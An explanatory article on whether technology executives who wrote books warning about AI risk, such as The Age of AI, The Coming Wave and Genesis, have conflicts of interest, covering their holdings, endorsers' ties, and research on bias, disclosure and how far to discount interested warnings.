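# Self-interest charges against AI risk books written by technology executives

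## What do the books warn of, and what did their authors own and run?

Since 2021 several technology executives have written popular books about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) while running, funding or advising companies that build it. Three get most of the attention. Eric Schmidt, chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, wrote *The Age of AI* (2021) with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote *The Coming Wave* (2023) with the writer Michael Bhaskar. Schmidt and Kissinger then wrote *Genesis* (2024) with Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's chief research and strategy officer.

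Critics accuse these authors of self-interest. The charge starts from a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person's private gain could influence a judgment others rely on, whether or not it does. Anyone can check for such a conflict by looking at the person's position, without knowing their motives. Some critics go further and allege regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules or regulators for their own benefit. They argue that a rule only a rich company can afford to follow protects established firms from new competitors. Others say that Schmidt's warnings help his investments, some of which are in defense. Defenders answer that people inside the industry know the technology best, and that a bad motive does not make a warning false.

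### Three warnings

In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher warn that people are coming to depend on systems whose decisions they do not understand or know how to control. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021), reviewing the book that November, took its main warning to be that AI will challenge the primacy of human reason. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* highlighted the book's warning about strategic uncertainty, in which rival states cannot judge the balance of power between them while disinformation crosses borders and machines can carry out strikes automatically.

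The proposals are mild by comparison. In *The Age of AI and Our Human Future*, Glenn names international agreements on the use of AI as a main theme. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a newspaper essay that accompanied the book, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher called the advance of AI inevitable and asked for a "middle course" between deferring to it and resisting it. They also asked for a US commission of thinkers from many fields, which would not by itself stop any company from building AI.

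Before *The Age of AI*, Kissinger wrote an essay, "How the Enlightenment Ends", that warned of machines displacing people with decisions nobody can comprehend. The reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* found that sentiment nowhere in the book and thought Kissinger had softened his view. But Nye found something close to the old warning in the same book, so it is hard to be confident that anything changed, let alone that the new co-authors were responsible.

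*The Coming Wave*, by Suleyman and Bhaskar, is more alarmed and much more specific. It pairs AI with synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms. They argue that useful technologies get cheaper and spread, and that almost nothing in history has stopped them. AI and synthetic biology, they warn, will soon let small groups do harm that once took an army, through engineered pandemics or huge cyberattacks. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor warned that one person with a DNA synthesizer, a machine costing a few tens of thousands of dollars, probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Governments may respond with mass surveillance, which he considers a disaster of its own. He also rejects giving up the technology, because he thinks stagnant societies tend to collapse.

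Suleyman sees the way through, if there is one, as containment, meaning the technical, legal and cultural means of keeping powerful technologies under human control, up to and including shutting them down. He titles his first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and a later one "Containment Must Be Possible". He lists "massive financial rewards" among the forces that make containment so hard, so he counts his own industry's profits as part of the problem. He doesn't excuse the builders, writing in a passage reprinted in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Rowe, 2025) that "more than anyone else it is up to us to face it".

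His last chapter has a ten-step plan, which P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* and the review *AI’s Wave*, in Issues in Science and Technology, both go through point by point:

1. Technical safety: fund an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, make companies spend a minimum share of research money on safety, and build a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: give outsiders the access they need to test whether safeguards work.
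3. Choke points: use scarce inputs, above all advanced chips, to slow development and buy time.
4. Makers: get critics to build technology themselves, and get builders to put controls in from the start.
5. Businesses: design companies that tie profit to a social purpose.
6. Governments: have states build technology, license advanced AI, track harms, and tax capital and automation.
7. Alliances: negotiate treaties on the model of nuclear ones, with an international body to audit AI.
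8. Culture: share failures quickly and openly, so that others can learn from them.
9. Movements: build public pressure on everyone responsible for the other steps.
10. Coherence: make all of these reinforce one another.

Some of these proposals, such as treaties, need governments. But a chief executive can raise spending on safety, let auditors in, choose a corporate structure and publish failures without waiting for anyone, so it is fair to judge executives who proposed those steps by whether they took them.

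Suleyman's positions on licensing and openness matter most for the charge of regulatory capture. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain AI systems. According to Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023), he wants it for "the most sophisticated AI systems", usually called frontier models. On openness, P2P Foundation quotes him as writing that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path". By "the narrow path" he means a balance between catastrophe and tyranny. He accepts that limiting openness means real censorship, possibly across borders, and admits he isn't always sure where the balance lies. Both positions would probably be harder on newcomers, and on people who give their models away, than on an established laboratory.

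*Genesis* came out on 19 November 2024, a year after Kissinger died at the age of 100. Kirkus Reviews' *Genesis* (2024) describes engineers in the book trying to build something modeled on the human brain and superior to it, without fully understanding it. Most people in the field would call the end point superintelligence, AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the book is about what happens when rulers can consult a machine that is always right. Citizens may resent giving up their free will, and autocrats may like the idea.

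Kissinger, Schmidt, and Mundie also warn, Coleman reports in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, that a few corporations, mostly American and Chinese, are gaining power that governments cannot match, while authoritarian states use AI for surveillance and repression. Their remedy is international cooperation. Kissinger had in mind something like the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, though Schmidt and Mundie cautioned that AI moves too fast for such agreements to be easy. After the book's publication, on Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), Mundie still called for a treaty-like consensus among governments and industry leaders.

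### What the authors owned and ran

Private citizens do not have to disclose their holdings when they publish a book, so any list of these authors' interests is a minimum. The evidence is also stronger for some authors than for others. Huttenlocher's entry relies on a legal filing, Amazon's *Notice of 2022 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2022). Suleyman's positions come from a World Economic Forum profile written soon after his book appeared, and Mundie's come from his publisher's page, Hachette Book Group's *Craig Mundie*.

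Information about Schmidt's interests is scattered across many sources. He chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which ran from 2018 to 2021. Fortune (2025) describes its privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which he co-founded in 2021. The AI company Anthropic (2021) named him among its investors, and Newsio (2022) reposted a CNBC investigation of his start-up holdings. The Revolving Door Project, whose staff are openly hostile to him, keeps a long list of his other interests, with few dates.

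| Author and book | Posts at publication | Known AI companies and investments | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eric Schmidt, *The Age of AI*, 2 November 2021 | Chair and major funder of SCSP; just finished as chair of NSCAI; co-founder of the venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors | Anthropic (May 2021); Beacon, which uses AI in freight logistics; through Innovation Endeavors, the military software company Rebellion Defense | Fortune, Anthropic, Newsio, Revolving Door Project |
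| Daniel Huttenlocher, *The Age of AI*, 2 November 2021 | Dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing; director of Amazon and of Corning; chair of the MacArthur Foundation | 1,036 Amazon shares (count from February 2022) | Amazon |
| Mustafa Suleyman, *The Coming Wave*, September 2023 | Chief executive of Inflection AI; venture partner at Greylock; board member of *The Economist*; senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center | Inflection AI, as co-founder; AI investing for Greylock | World Economic Forum |
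| Michael Bhaskar, *The Coming Wave*, September 2023 | Writer and publisher | None in his author biography | Suleyman and Bhaskar |
| Eric Schmidt, *Genesis*, 19 November 2024 | Chair and major funder of SCSP; chairman of SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum computing company; co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, which funds AI research | SandboxAQ; Innovation Endeavors; the 2021 investment in Anthropic; a military drone venture | Fortune, Revolving Door Project, Anthropic |
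| Craig Mundie, *Genesis*, 19 November 2024 | President of Mundie & Associates; adviser to Microsoft | Investor in or adviser to early-stage AI companies, which his publisher does not name | Hachette Book Group |

Among the six entries, Suleyman was the most exposed to the charge of self-interest and the most open about his position. At publication he was running Inflection, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose), which he left for Microsoft about six months later. In the first chapter he calls himself "a founder of two AI companies" and writes, "I am biased when it comes to the question of whether this matters." In that passage he concedes that people who build AI tend to think it is important, but he does not address the critics' worry that licensing might suit the head of an AI company.

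Readers of *The Age of AI* learned less about its authors' interests, at least from the newspaper essay. Its author note describes Schmidt as a former chief executive and chairman of Google and its parent company, and Huttenlocher as an MIT dean. It doesn't mention Schmidt's investments or Huttenlocher's seat on Amazon's board. Nye opened his review with a joke that called Schmidt "a retired Big Tech CEO", although Schmidt had invested in Anthropic six months earlier.

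Huttenlocher joined Amazon's board in September 2016, five years before the book came out, and was still a director when Amazon filed its proxy statement in April 2022. His shares were worth about $3 million at the time, a tiny fraction of the company but not a trivial sum for a dean. His role on the board may matter more than the money. In that filing, five months after he published a book about shaping AI with human values, the board urged shareholders to reject a proposal for a report on Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The report would have examined whether the service endangered privacy and civil rights, and whether Amazon might sell it to repressive governments. The board replied that Amazon already had safeguards, including a moratorium on police use, and that the proposal relied on outdated claims. The recommendation was collective, so it doesn't show what Huttenlocher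 personally thought.

Mundie's ties are less clear. He left Microsoft in 2014 after 22 years there, and Hachette Book Group says he still advises the company on quantum computing and cybersecurity, with no mention of AI. That description understates his involvement with AI. Around 2023 the magazine Worth reported that he had helped bring about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had access to the most advanced versions of OpenAI's models. An undated speaker biography, COSM's *Craig Mundie*, lists OpenAI among the organizations he advises, though it is unclear whether he still advised it when *Genesis* was published.

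In the same Worth article, Mundie praised OpenAI for releasing its systems early and learning from how people used them. "It's hard to think through regulations before you've built anything," he told the magazine. This view is compatible with wanting a treaty later, but it is also what OpenAI and Microsoft would have wanted a prominent adviser to say in 2023.

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, Alex Karp argues that American engineers should build for national defense, including AI weapons. Karp runs Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and intelligence agencies. If governments agree with him, they buy more from companies like Palantir, and any reader can see that interest and discount the argument accordingly. Schmidt and Suleyman, by contrast, ask for limits on a technology they profit from, which seems to go against their own interest.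 A critic who accuses them of self-interest has to explain how the limits, or the alarm, would benefit them.

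## When does a personal stake count against a warning?

Even if a critic does find a way that Schmidt or Suleyman profits from alarm about AI, it isn't obvious what readers should conclude. Critics tend to treat three separate claims as one: that the author has a motive for the warning, that the author doesn't believe it, and that it is false. A man who sells smoke alarms has a motive to warn people about house fires, but he may well be sincere, and house fires do kill people. Fires would be just as dangerous if he were insincere.

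### Motive, sincerity and truth

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a claim is false from its origin. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, describes it as drawing a conclusion solely from where a claim came from. But the philosopher Kevin Klement argues that reasoning from origins can be sound, and that it is far more likely to succeed when it supports a belief than when it attacks one. For example, learning that a forecast of rain came from a good model is a reason to expect rain, while learning that it came from a coin toss doesn't change the chance of rain.

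In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2010) discusses a parent who tells a child not to smoke. The child replies that the parent smokes. This is a fair point if the child is questioning the parent's sincerity. It is a fallacy if the child concludes that smoking is harmless, because the parent's habit doesn't affect whether smoking is harmful. Walton therefore recommends checking whether a critic is only questioning the speaker's credibility or calling the conclusion false. He also allows the speaker to explain the inconsistency. The parent might say that nicotine is addictive, which is another reason not to start.

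With Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, Walton also set out the standard form of an argument from bias. It concludes only that the biased person's argument deserves less credibility than it would otherwise have. But one of its premises is that the person is morally bad, and *Cognitive Biases And Logical Fallacies* (2014), a conference paper on argumentation, objects to that. People can be biased without knowing it, and pointing this out need not be an attack on their character. A critic of the AI books can therefore hold that Suleyman's position distorts his judgment without calling him a liar. That weaker charge is much easier to support, since it doesn't require knowing whether he believes what he writes.

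Some critics go too far and treat a personal stake as disqualifying. Walton (2006) analyzes this in *Poisoning the Well* as a tactic for silencing an opponent. If nobody who profits from AI may speak about its dangers, no executive's evidence can count, however good it is.

A personal stake counts against a warning mostly when readers have to take the author's word for something. In *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, Aikin (2025) distinguishes testimony from argument. An audience can check the reasons in an argument without trusting anybody, but testimony depends on the speaker, so the audience needs to know whether the speaker is competent, sincere and fair to the other side. A conflict of interest is relevant to that judgment. Aikin thinks it should ideally lead people to consult other sources before accepting the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

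*The Coming Wave* makes some claims that anyone can check, such as the price of a DNA synthesizer. But when the head of an AI company describes where the technology is going, readers rely partly on what he has seen and they haven't. Aikin points out that even the checkable arguments require some trust, because an author can leave out evidence that would undermine them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, warns in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019) that people can invent a bias to explain away any opinion they dislike. He still thinks a bias can be worth mentioning in some cases, including when it is surprising, when someone can measure it, or when an unbiased alternative exists. By that standard, Schmidt's stake in Anthropic was worth pointing out to readers of the 2021 newspaper essay. There is less reason to tell readers of *The Coming Wave* that Suleyman runs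 an AI company, since that would probably surprise few of them.

### How large should the discount be?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can put a size on the discount. The numbers here are invented. Say a reader starts out thinking there is a 0.3 chance that some danger is serious, and that an author would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were. A disinterested author would also warn, mistakenly, with probability 0.1 if it were not serious. After the warning, the chance that the danger is serious is

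(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

If the author stands to gain from alarm, and this raises the chance of a warning about a danger that isn't serious to 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.27 / 0.69, or about 0.39. The warning then raises the reader's estimate that the danger is serious only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.39.

| Author | Chance of warning if danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | Reader's belief after the warning |
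| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinterested and well informed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Stake in raising alarm | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| Would warn regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Stake in keeping quiet | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Disinterested but poorly informed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 |

How far a warning should move the reader depends on how much more likely the author is to give it when the danger is serious than when it isn't. That ratio is nine to one for the disinterested, well-informed author and only three to two for the author with a stake in alarm. If an author would warn regardless, the ratio is one and the reader's belief stays at 0.3. Belief falls below 0.3 only if the author is *more* likely to warn when the danger isn't serious, and it would be very strange for self-interest to have that effect. A motive can make a warning worthless, but it can't turn the warning into evidence of safety,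 so a critic who thinks AI is safe needs some other reason.

In this example, only the figure of 0.6 weakens the warning, and nobody can get that figure just by looking up what an author owns. A reader who knows about the stake, but thinks it equally likely that it does or doesn't sway the author, should use the average of 0.1 and 0.6. That gives a belief of about 0.52, still well above the starting point. A list of investments is therefore only a starting point for the real dispute, which is about how strongly the interest affects what the author says.

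### Cheap talk and costly statements

Economists call a message cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report, and whose interests differ somewhat from the sender's. In the model, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the truth.

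Suppose, for example, that danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that an author wants readers to be 0.1 more worried than the facts warrant. Suppose also that the readers know this. If they believed her exact figures, she would add 0.1 to each. They would then subtract 0.1, she would add more, and exact figures would become meaningless.

The author can still credibly send two vague messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Readers who hear the low message estimate the danger at 0.15, the middle of its range, and readers who hear the high one estimate it at 0.65. If the true danger is 0.3, the author wants readers to estimate it at 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she doesn't care which message she sends. If the danger is lower she prefers the low message, and if it's higher she prefers the high one, so she reports the right range. With a bias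 that size, she can't credibly be more precise. If she wants readers to overestimate the danger by 0.25 or more, she can't credibly tell them anything.

A known interest, then, makes a warning vaguer well before it makes it useless. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, but messages carry no information if one's gain is always the other's loss. Technology executives and their readers are between these extremes. Neither group wants an engineered pandemic, but they may disagree about who should be licensed to build AI.

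Talk is more informative when the speaker gives something up. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who showed that senders can communicate more if they can destroy some of their own money as part of the message. The sacrifice has to be one that an insincere person would be less willing to make. Holding back a profitable product over a safety problem makes sense for a chief executive if the problem is real, but much less sense if the executive privately thinks it's imaginary.

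The legal exception for statements against interest relies on the same idea. American courts admit some hearsay if the statement was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In the table above, the author with a stake in keeping quiet warns of a serious danger only half the time. But she almost never raises a false alarm, so her warning raises the reader's belief to 0.91.

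By this measure, a popular book requires little sacrifice. It earns its author royalties and speaking invitations, and writing "AI could be catastrophic" doesn't oblige the author to stop selling AI. Suleyman's admission that profits get in the way of containment is somewhat awkward for someone running a company, but he gave up nothing by writing it. However, *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and perfectly verifiable disclosure as the ends of a continuum, and a book falls somewhere between them because journalists and employees can quote it back at its author years later.

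### How much do conflicts bend expert judgment?

Nobody has measured how much a stake in an AI company distorts a book about AI. The closest large body of evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, pooled findings from 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results on effectiveness and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions.

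Ordinary quality checks didn't reveal the difference. Industry-sponsored studies were no worse than others at randomizing patients or keeping track of them, and were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies. At least part of the bias seems to arise when researchers interpret their results, and a book about the future of AI is mostly interpretation.

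These effects are not enormous. If a stake raised the rate of false warnings in the Bayesian example by the same third, from 0.1 to 0.134, a warning would still lift belief to about 0.74, so the rate of 0.6 used there is a harsh assumption. The comparison is rough, since Cochrane counted all favorable conclusions, not only the wrong ones. Drug trials also have protocols and regulators to constrain researchers, while a popular book may have no check beyond an editor.

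In nutrition the gap looks bigger. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavorable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

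But a financial interest doesn't always bias results in the expected direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* covers 49 studies of these cholesterol drugs done before trials in people. The estimated effect was nearly three times as large in the studies without industry money, although industry was the sole sponsor of only three of the 49. One possible reason is that a company wants to find out whether a drug will fail before it pays for trials in people. AI companies also have mixed interests, since frightening the public might help them in some ways and calming it might help them in others.

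### Does admitting a bias help?

Suleyman told his readers that he was biased, but he may not deserve full credit for that, because disclosure can make things worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators and had them value six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a written suggestion from an adviser. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators who got advice from these conflicted advisers also got a note, in large bold type, revealing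 how the adviser earned money.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average guess by estimators | Average size of estimators' errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure pushed the advice up by another $4. Estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They made larger errors and earned less, though the fall in earnings was just short of significance.

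Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers expect the audience to discount what they say, so they overstate to compensate. They also feel less guilty because the audience has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in later experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* and again concluded that they can make advisers' advice more biased.

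Most people underestimated the coin jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further off. To avoid this flaw, the researchers ran another experiment with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested prices of around $204,000. Advisers with an interest in high guesses suggested about $236,000 when that interest was undisclosed and about $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. The same pattern appeared in each of the four rounds.

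In the coin experiment, advisers also gave private estimates of each jar and earned money for accuracy. Those who wanted high guesses privately valued the jars at almost $17 on average, against $15.62 for the others. The difference could easily be chance, but it would fit with the possibility that some advisers had convinced themselves that their biased advice was right, and with the research Cain cites in which bias is more often unconscious than deliberate.

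Audiences are bad at correcting for this. In an unpublished experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions moved the answers a great deal, and the warnings made no significant difference.

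Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) reply that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They consider even a disclosed conflict dangerous when the bias is unintentional, as they think it often is in medicine. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave the advisers in a coin-jar experiment reputations to protect. They argue that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

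Authors like Schmidt and Suleyman have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous students in these experiments, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to them. Nor do the results mean that Suleyman should have kept quiet about his companies. But readers can't tell from "I am biased" how far to adjust, or in which direction, and the experiments suggest that most of them will adjust too little.

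### What insiders can see

This matters mainly because readers often can't get the same information from someone without a stake. People inside an AI company can use models it hasn't released. They also know which tests went badly before a launch, how many people and how much computing power actually go to safety, and what happens in meetings when a safety check threatens a deadline. An outside critic with no financial stake has nothing like Mundie's reported access to OpenAI's best models.

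Slate Star Codex argues that the person closest to an issue is likely to be more biased but also better informed, and admits to having no clear rule for when one outweighs the other. The Bayesian table shows that the two can balance. A disinterested commentator who knows little, and who warns of serious dangers only somewhat more often than of imaginary ones, moves the reader to a probability of 0.39, the same as the well-informed author with a stake in alarm. Telling readers to listen to independent voices instead of the executives therefore helps only if those voices are knowledgeable.

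The executives' advantage as insiders is limited to their own systems and companies, and their books cover much more. Suleyman's worst case is an engineered pandemic, which is mainly a question about biology, and his figure of a billion deaths came from somebody else. Running an AI laboratory also gives no special insight into whether a treaty would hold. On such questions the executives are well-connected amateurs, with little inside knowledge to offset their personal stake.

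Insiders are most useful on matters that outsiders can't check, but those are also the matters on which they can most easily shade the truth. They can address this by publishing test results and letting auditors in, so that readers don't have to take their word. When an executive could release the evidence behind a warning and chooses not to, readers can reasonably ask why, though trade secrets and security will sometimes be a fair answer.

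### Four tests

Four questions do most of the work in judging an interested author's warning.

1. Would interest alone predict the statement? If the author would have said it anyway, it carries no information. Critics have to commit themselves to a direction here. Some say that warnings bring in rules that keep competitors out, and others that they advertise how powerful the product is. Either could be right, but a critic who would have explained a cheerful book by self-interest too has a theory that no book could contradict.

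2. Did it cost the author anything? A delayed release, lost revenue or a real surrender of control would count. Good reviews and a place on a conference stage don't.

3. Do people without the stake confirm it? In the Bayesian example, a warning from the disinterested, well-informed author on top of the interested one's lifts belief from 0.39 to about 0.85. This works only if the second person reached the conclusion separately and knows the subject. Somebody who read the book and found it persuasive adds very little. People who have left the industry can be especially useful, although they may bring grievances or new employers with them.

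4. Did later conduct match it? Conduct is evidence of whether the author meant the warning, and only weakly of whether the warning is true, as with the parent who smokes. Authors should also get a chance to explain. An executive who keeps building will usually say that competitors would go ahead regardless, and this may even be correct. The excuse is more convincing from someone who also took the steps that competition didn't prevent, such as reporting failures openly.

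## What did endorsers and reviewers say about the authors' interests?

Readers who want to know whether people without a stake agree with an author can start with the endorsements, which publishers request from well-known people before a book comes out. *The Coming Wave* has a dozen on its back cover and six more pages of them before the title page, according to *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a review from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group concerned with human genetic technologies. The book's website has a page, *Praise for The Coming Wave*, with 34 quotations, three from the press and 31 from individuals.

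### Praise from Inflection's investors

Three of those 31 people, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, had invested in Suleyman's company, Inflection AI. They joined its first funding round in early 2022, so they probably had a stake whenever they wrote their endorsements. On 29 June 2023, about ten weeks before the book's publication, Inflection AI (2023) named them among the leaders of a new round. Hoffman had also co-founded the company with Suleyman.

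The website credits Hoffman as "Co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection", which discloses the connection. It credits Gates as co-founder of Microsoft and Schmidt as former chief executive of Google and co-author of *The Age of AI*, but doesn't mention Inflection for either. Schmidt wrote that "nobody is better placed to outline the risks and rewards" of the technology. Penguin Random House, the publisher, cut his endorsement to a few adjectives on its own page and identified him only by his former job at Google.

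This is easy to overstate, because the investors earned nothing from sales of the book. Any gain was indirect, since a bestseller might help Suleyman raise money, hire people or get a hearing in Washington. Many readers also know that endorsements are often favors between acquaintances. But few would have guessed that Gates or Schmidt owned part of Suleyman's company, which the credits could have disclosed in a few words.

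Gates was still recommending the book in December 2024, when he called it "the book I recommend more than any other on AI", according to Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'*. The passage Slashdot quoted describes Suleyman's career at DeepMind, Inflection and Microsoft but doesn't mention that Gates had invested in Inflection. Later publicity for the book, reproduced by the bookseller Tertulia, includes Gates's "My favorite book on AI" and a list of publications that chose it as a best book of the year. The list includes *The Economist*, whose board Suleyman sat on when the book came out, though that doesn't mean he had any say in the choice.

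Hoffman also reviewed the book on LinkedIn, and P2P Foundation's *Coming Wave* reprints part of the review. He recalls warning Suleyman, who was still writing, that dwelling on risks "might do more harm than good" because people might panic. Hoffman co-founded Inflection, so his advice is a difficulty for critics who think alarm obviously served the company. But it is weak evidence that raising alarm went against Inflection's interests, because the review also promotes the company's products and the story makes Suleyman look principled.

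### The endorsers of *Genesis*

A year later Suleyman returned Schmidt's compliment, calling *Genesis* "an essential read" by "three extraordinary thinkers", according to Barnes & Noble. By then he was running Microsoft's AI division, and Mundie, one of the three, was advising the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called *Genesis* an "important book" in an endorsement that The National CIO Review prints in full.

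| Endorser | Book | Credit | Tie to an author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reid Hoffman | *The Coming Wave* | Co-founder of LinkedIn and Inflection | Founded Inflection with Suleyman and invested in it |
| Bill Gates | *The Coming Wave* | Co-founder of Microsoft | Invested in Inflection |
| Eric Schmidt | *The Coming Wave* | Former CEO of Google; co-author of *The Age of AI* | Invested in Inflection |
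| Meghan O'Sullivan | *The Coming Wave* | Director of Harvard's Belfer Center | Suleyman was a senior fellow at the center |
| Mustafa Suleyman | *Genesis* | Name only, at Barnes & Noble | Schmidt had invested in Inflection; Mundie advised Microsoft |
| Sam Altman | *Genesis* | CEO of OpenAI | Mundie reportedly helped arrange OpenAI's deal with Microsoft |

Gates also endorsed *Genesis*, as did Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, according to the New York Journal of Books. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote its foreword. A year earlier, in Bloomberg, he had called *The Coming Wave* "the book you cannot afford not to read". Ferguson has no known stake in Inflection, and his role as Kissinger's biographer probably explains the foreword. Still, several people praised both books, so the praise for one is not fully independent of the praise for the other.

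Most endorsers of *The Coming Wave* had no known stake in Inflection. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Russell's support counts most, because he knows the subject and had been warning about loss of control over AI for years before the book. Schneier recommended the book as a view "from the ultimate insider", so he was relying on Suleyman's position as well as vouching for him. Kahneman did not specialize in AI or pathogens. On engineered pandemics, where Suleyman has no inside knowledge, the most useful endorsement is probably from Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who wrote of having to steer between "accessible catastrophe" and constant surveillance.

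These endorsements show that some well-informed people with no known stake thought the warning was worth considering, but not that anyone checked it. Publishers choose whom to ask and print only the replies they like.

### Insider status as a recommendation

Reviewers are freer to object, but many also treated the authors' careers as a reason to listen. Kirkus Reviews began its starred review of *The Coming Wave* by admitting that Suleyman, as head of Inflection, "might seem like a strange person" to be warning readers about AI. The reviewer concluded that he was fearful precisely because he was an expert. That may be true, but the reviewer assumed he was sincere and didn't ask whether any of his proposals would help Inflection. In India, Deccan Herald's *AI where's the control key* also mentioned his two companies without objection.

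The reviewers of *Genesis* were no more curious about possible self-interest. Kirkus Reviews called Schmidt and Mundie "Recognized AI experts" and listed the jobs they had held at Google and Microsoft. Coleman credited the book with combining the "analytical rigor" of a statesman, an entrepreneur and a strategist. Neither Kirkus's reviewer nor the publicity for *The Coming Wave* mentioned what Schmidt currently owned. Readers mostly learned about the old Google job that gives him authority rather than the current investments that might bias him.

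### Vanity, naivety and thin evidence

Other reviewers criticized the authors without accusing them of having a financial motive. Publishers Weekly, in an otherwise favorable review, thought that Suleyman's account of DeepMind's achievements "can come across as self-serving". This is a complaint about vanity, since Suleyman no longer worked at DeepMind, and he could exaggerate his past successes and still be right about the risks ahead.

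In *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs called many of Suleyman's proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic" but his effort "sincere". They compared him to the scientists behind the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, who feared the weapons they had created. The comparison is generous, because those scientists had no commercial interest in selling the weapons. Mitcham and Fuchs objected mainly to his "Apollo program" for AI safety. They argued that an international safety program would be far messier than Apollo, itself a daunting project, and more like ending poverty than reaching the moon.

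The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey raised a related worry in *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, that one big central project might discourage the unusual approaches that turn out to be safer, since researchers barely agree on how to give an AI its goals. He called Suleyman a "reputable authority" but guessed that perhaps 2% of readers would change their minds, because ordinary readers would struggle to tell his warnings from the usual hype about new technology. If that's right, Suleyman's reputation did little to make the warning credible to people who weren't already worried.

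Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed the book for Air University, found it "well-intentioned" and "overly alarmist". He thought Suleyman overstated the threat from AI and synthetic biology, neglected the benefits, and proposed steps that were "grandiose and largely unattainable". A critic who suspects self-interest could cite these faults as evidence, since an author who profits from alarm but doesn't want to be constrained might exaggerate the danger and propose a plan that nobody will carry out. A sincere author who is frightened and short of ideas might do the same, and Worley seems to have read Suleyman that way.

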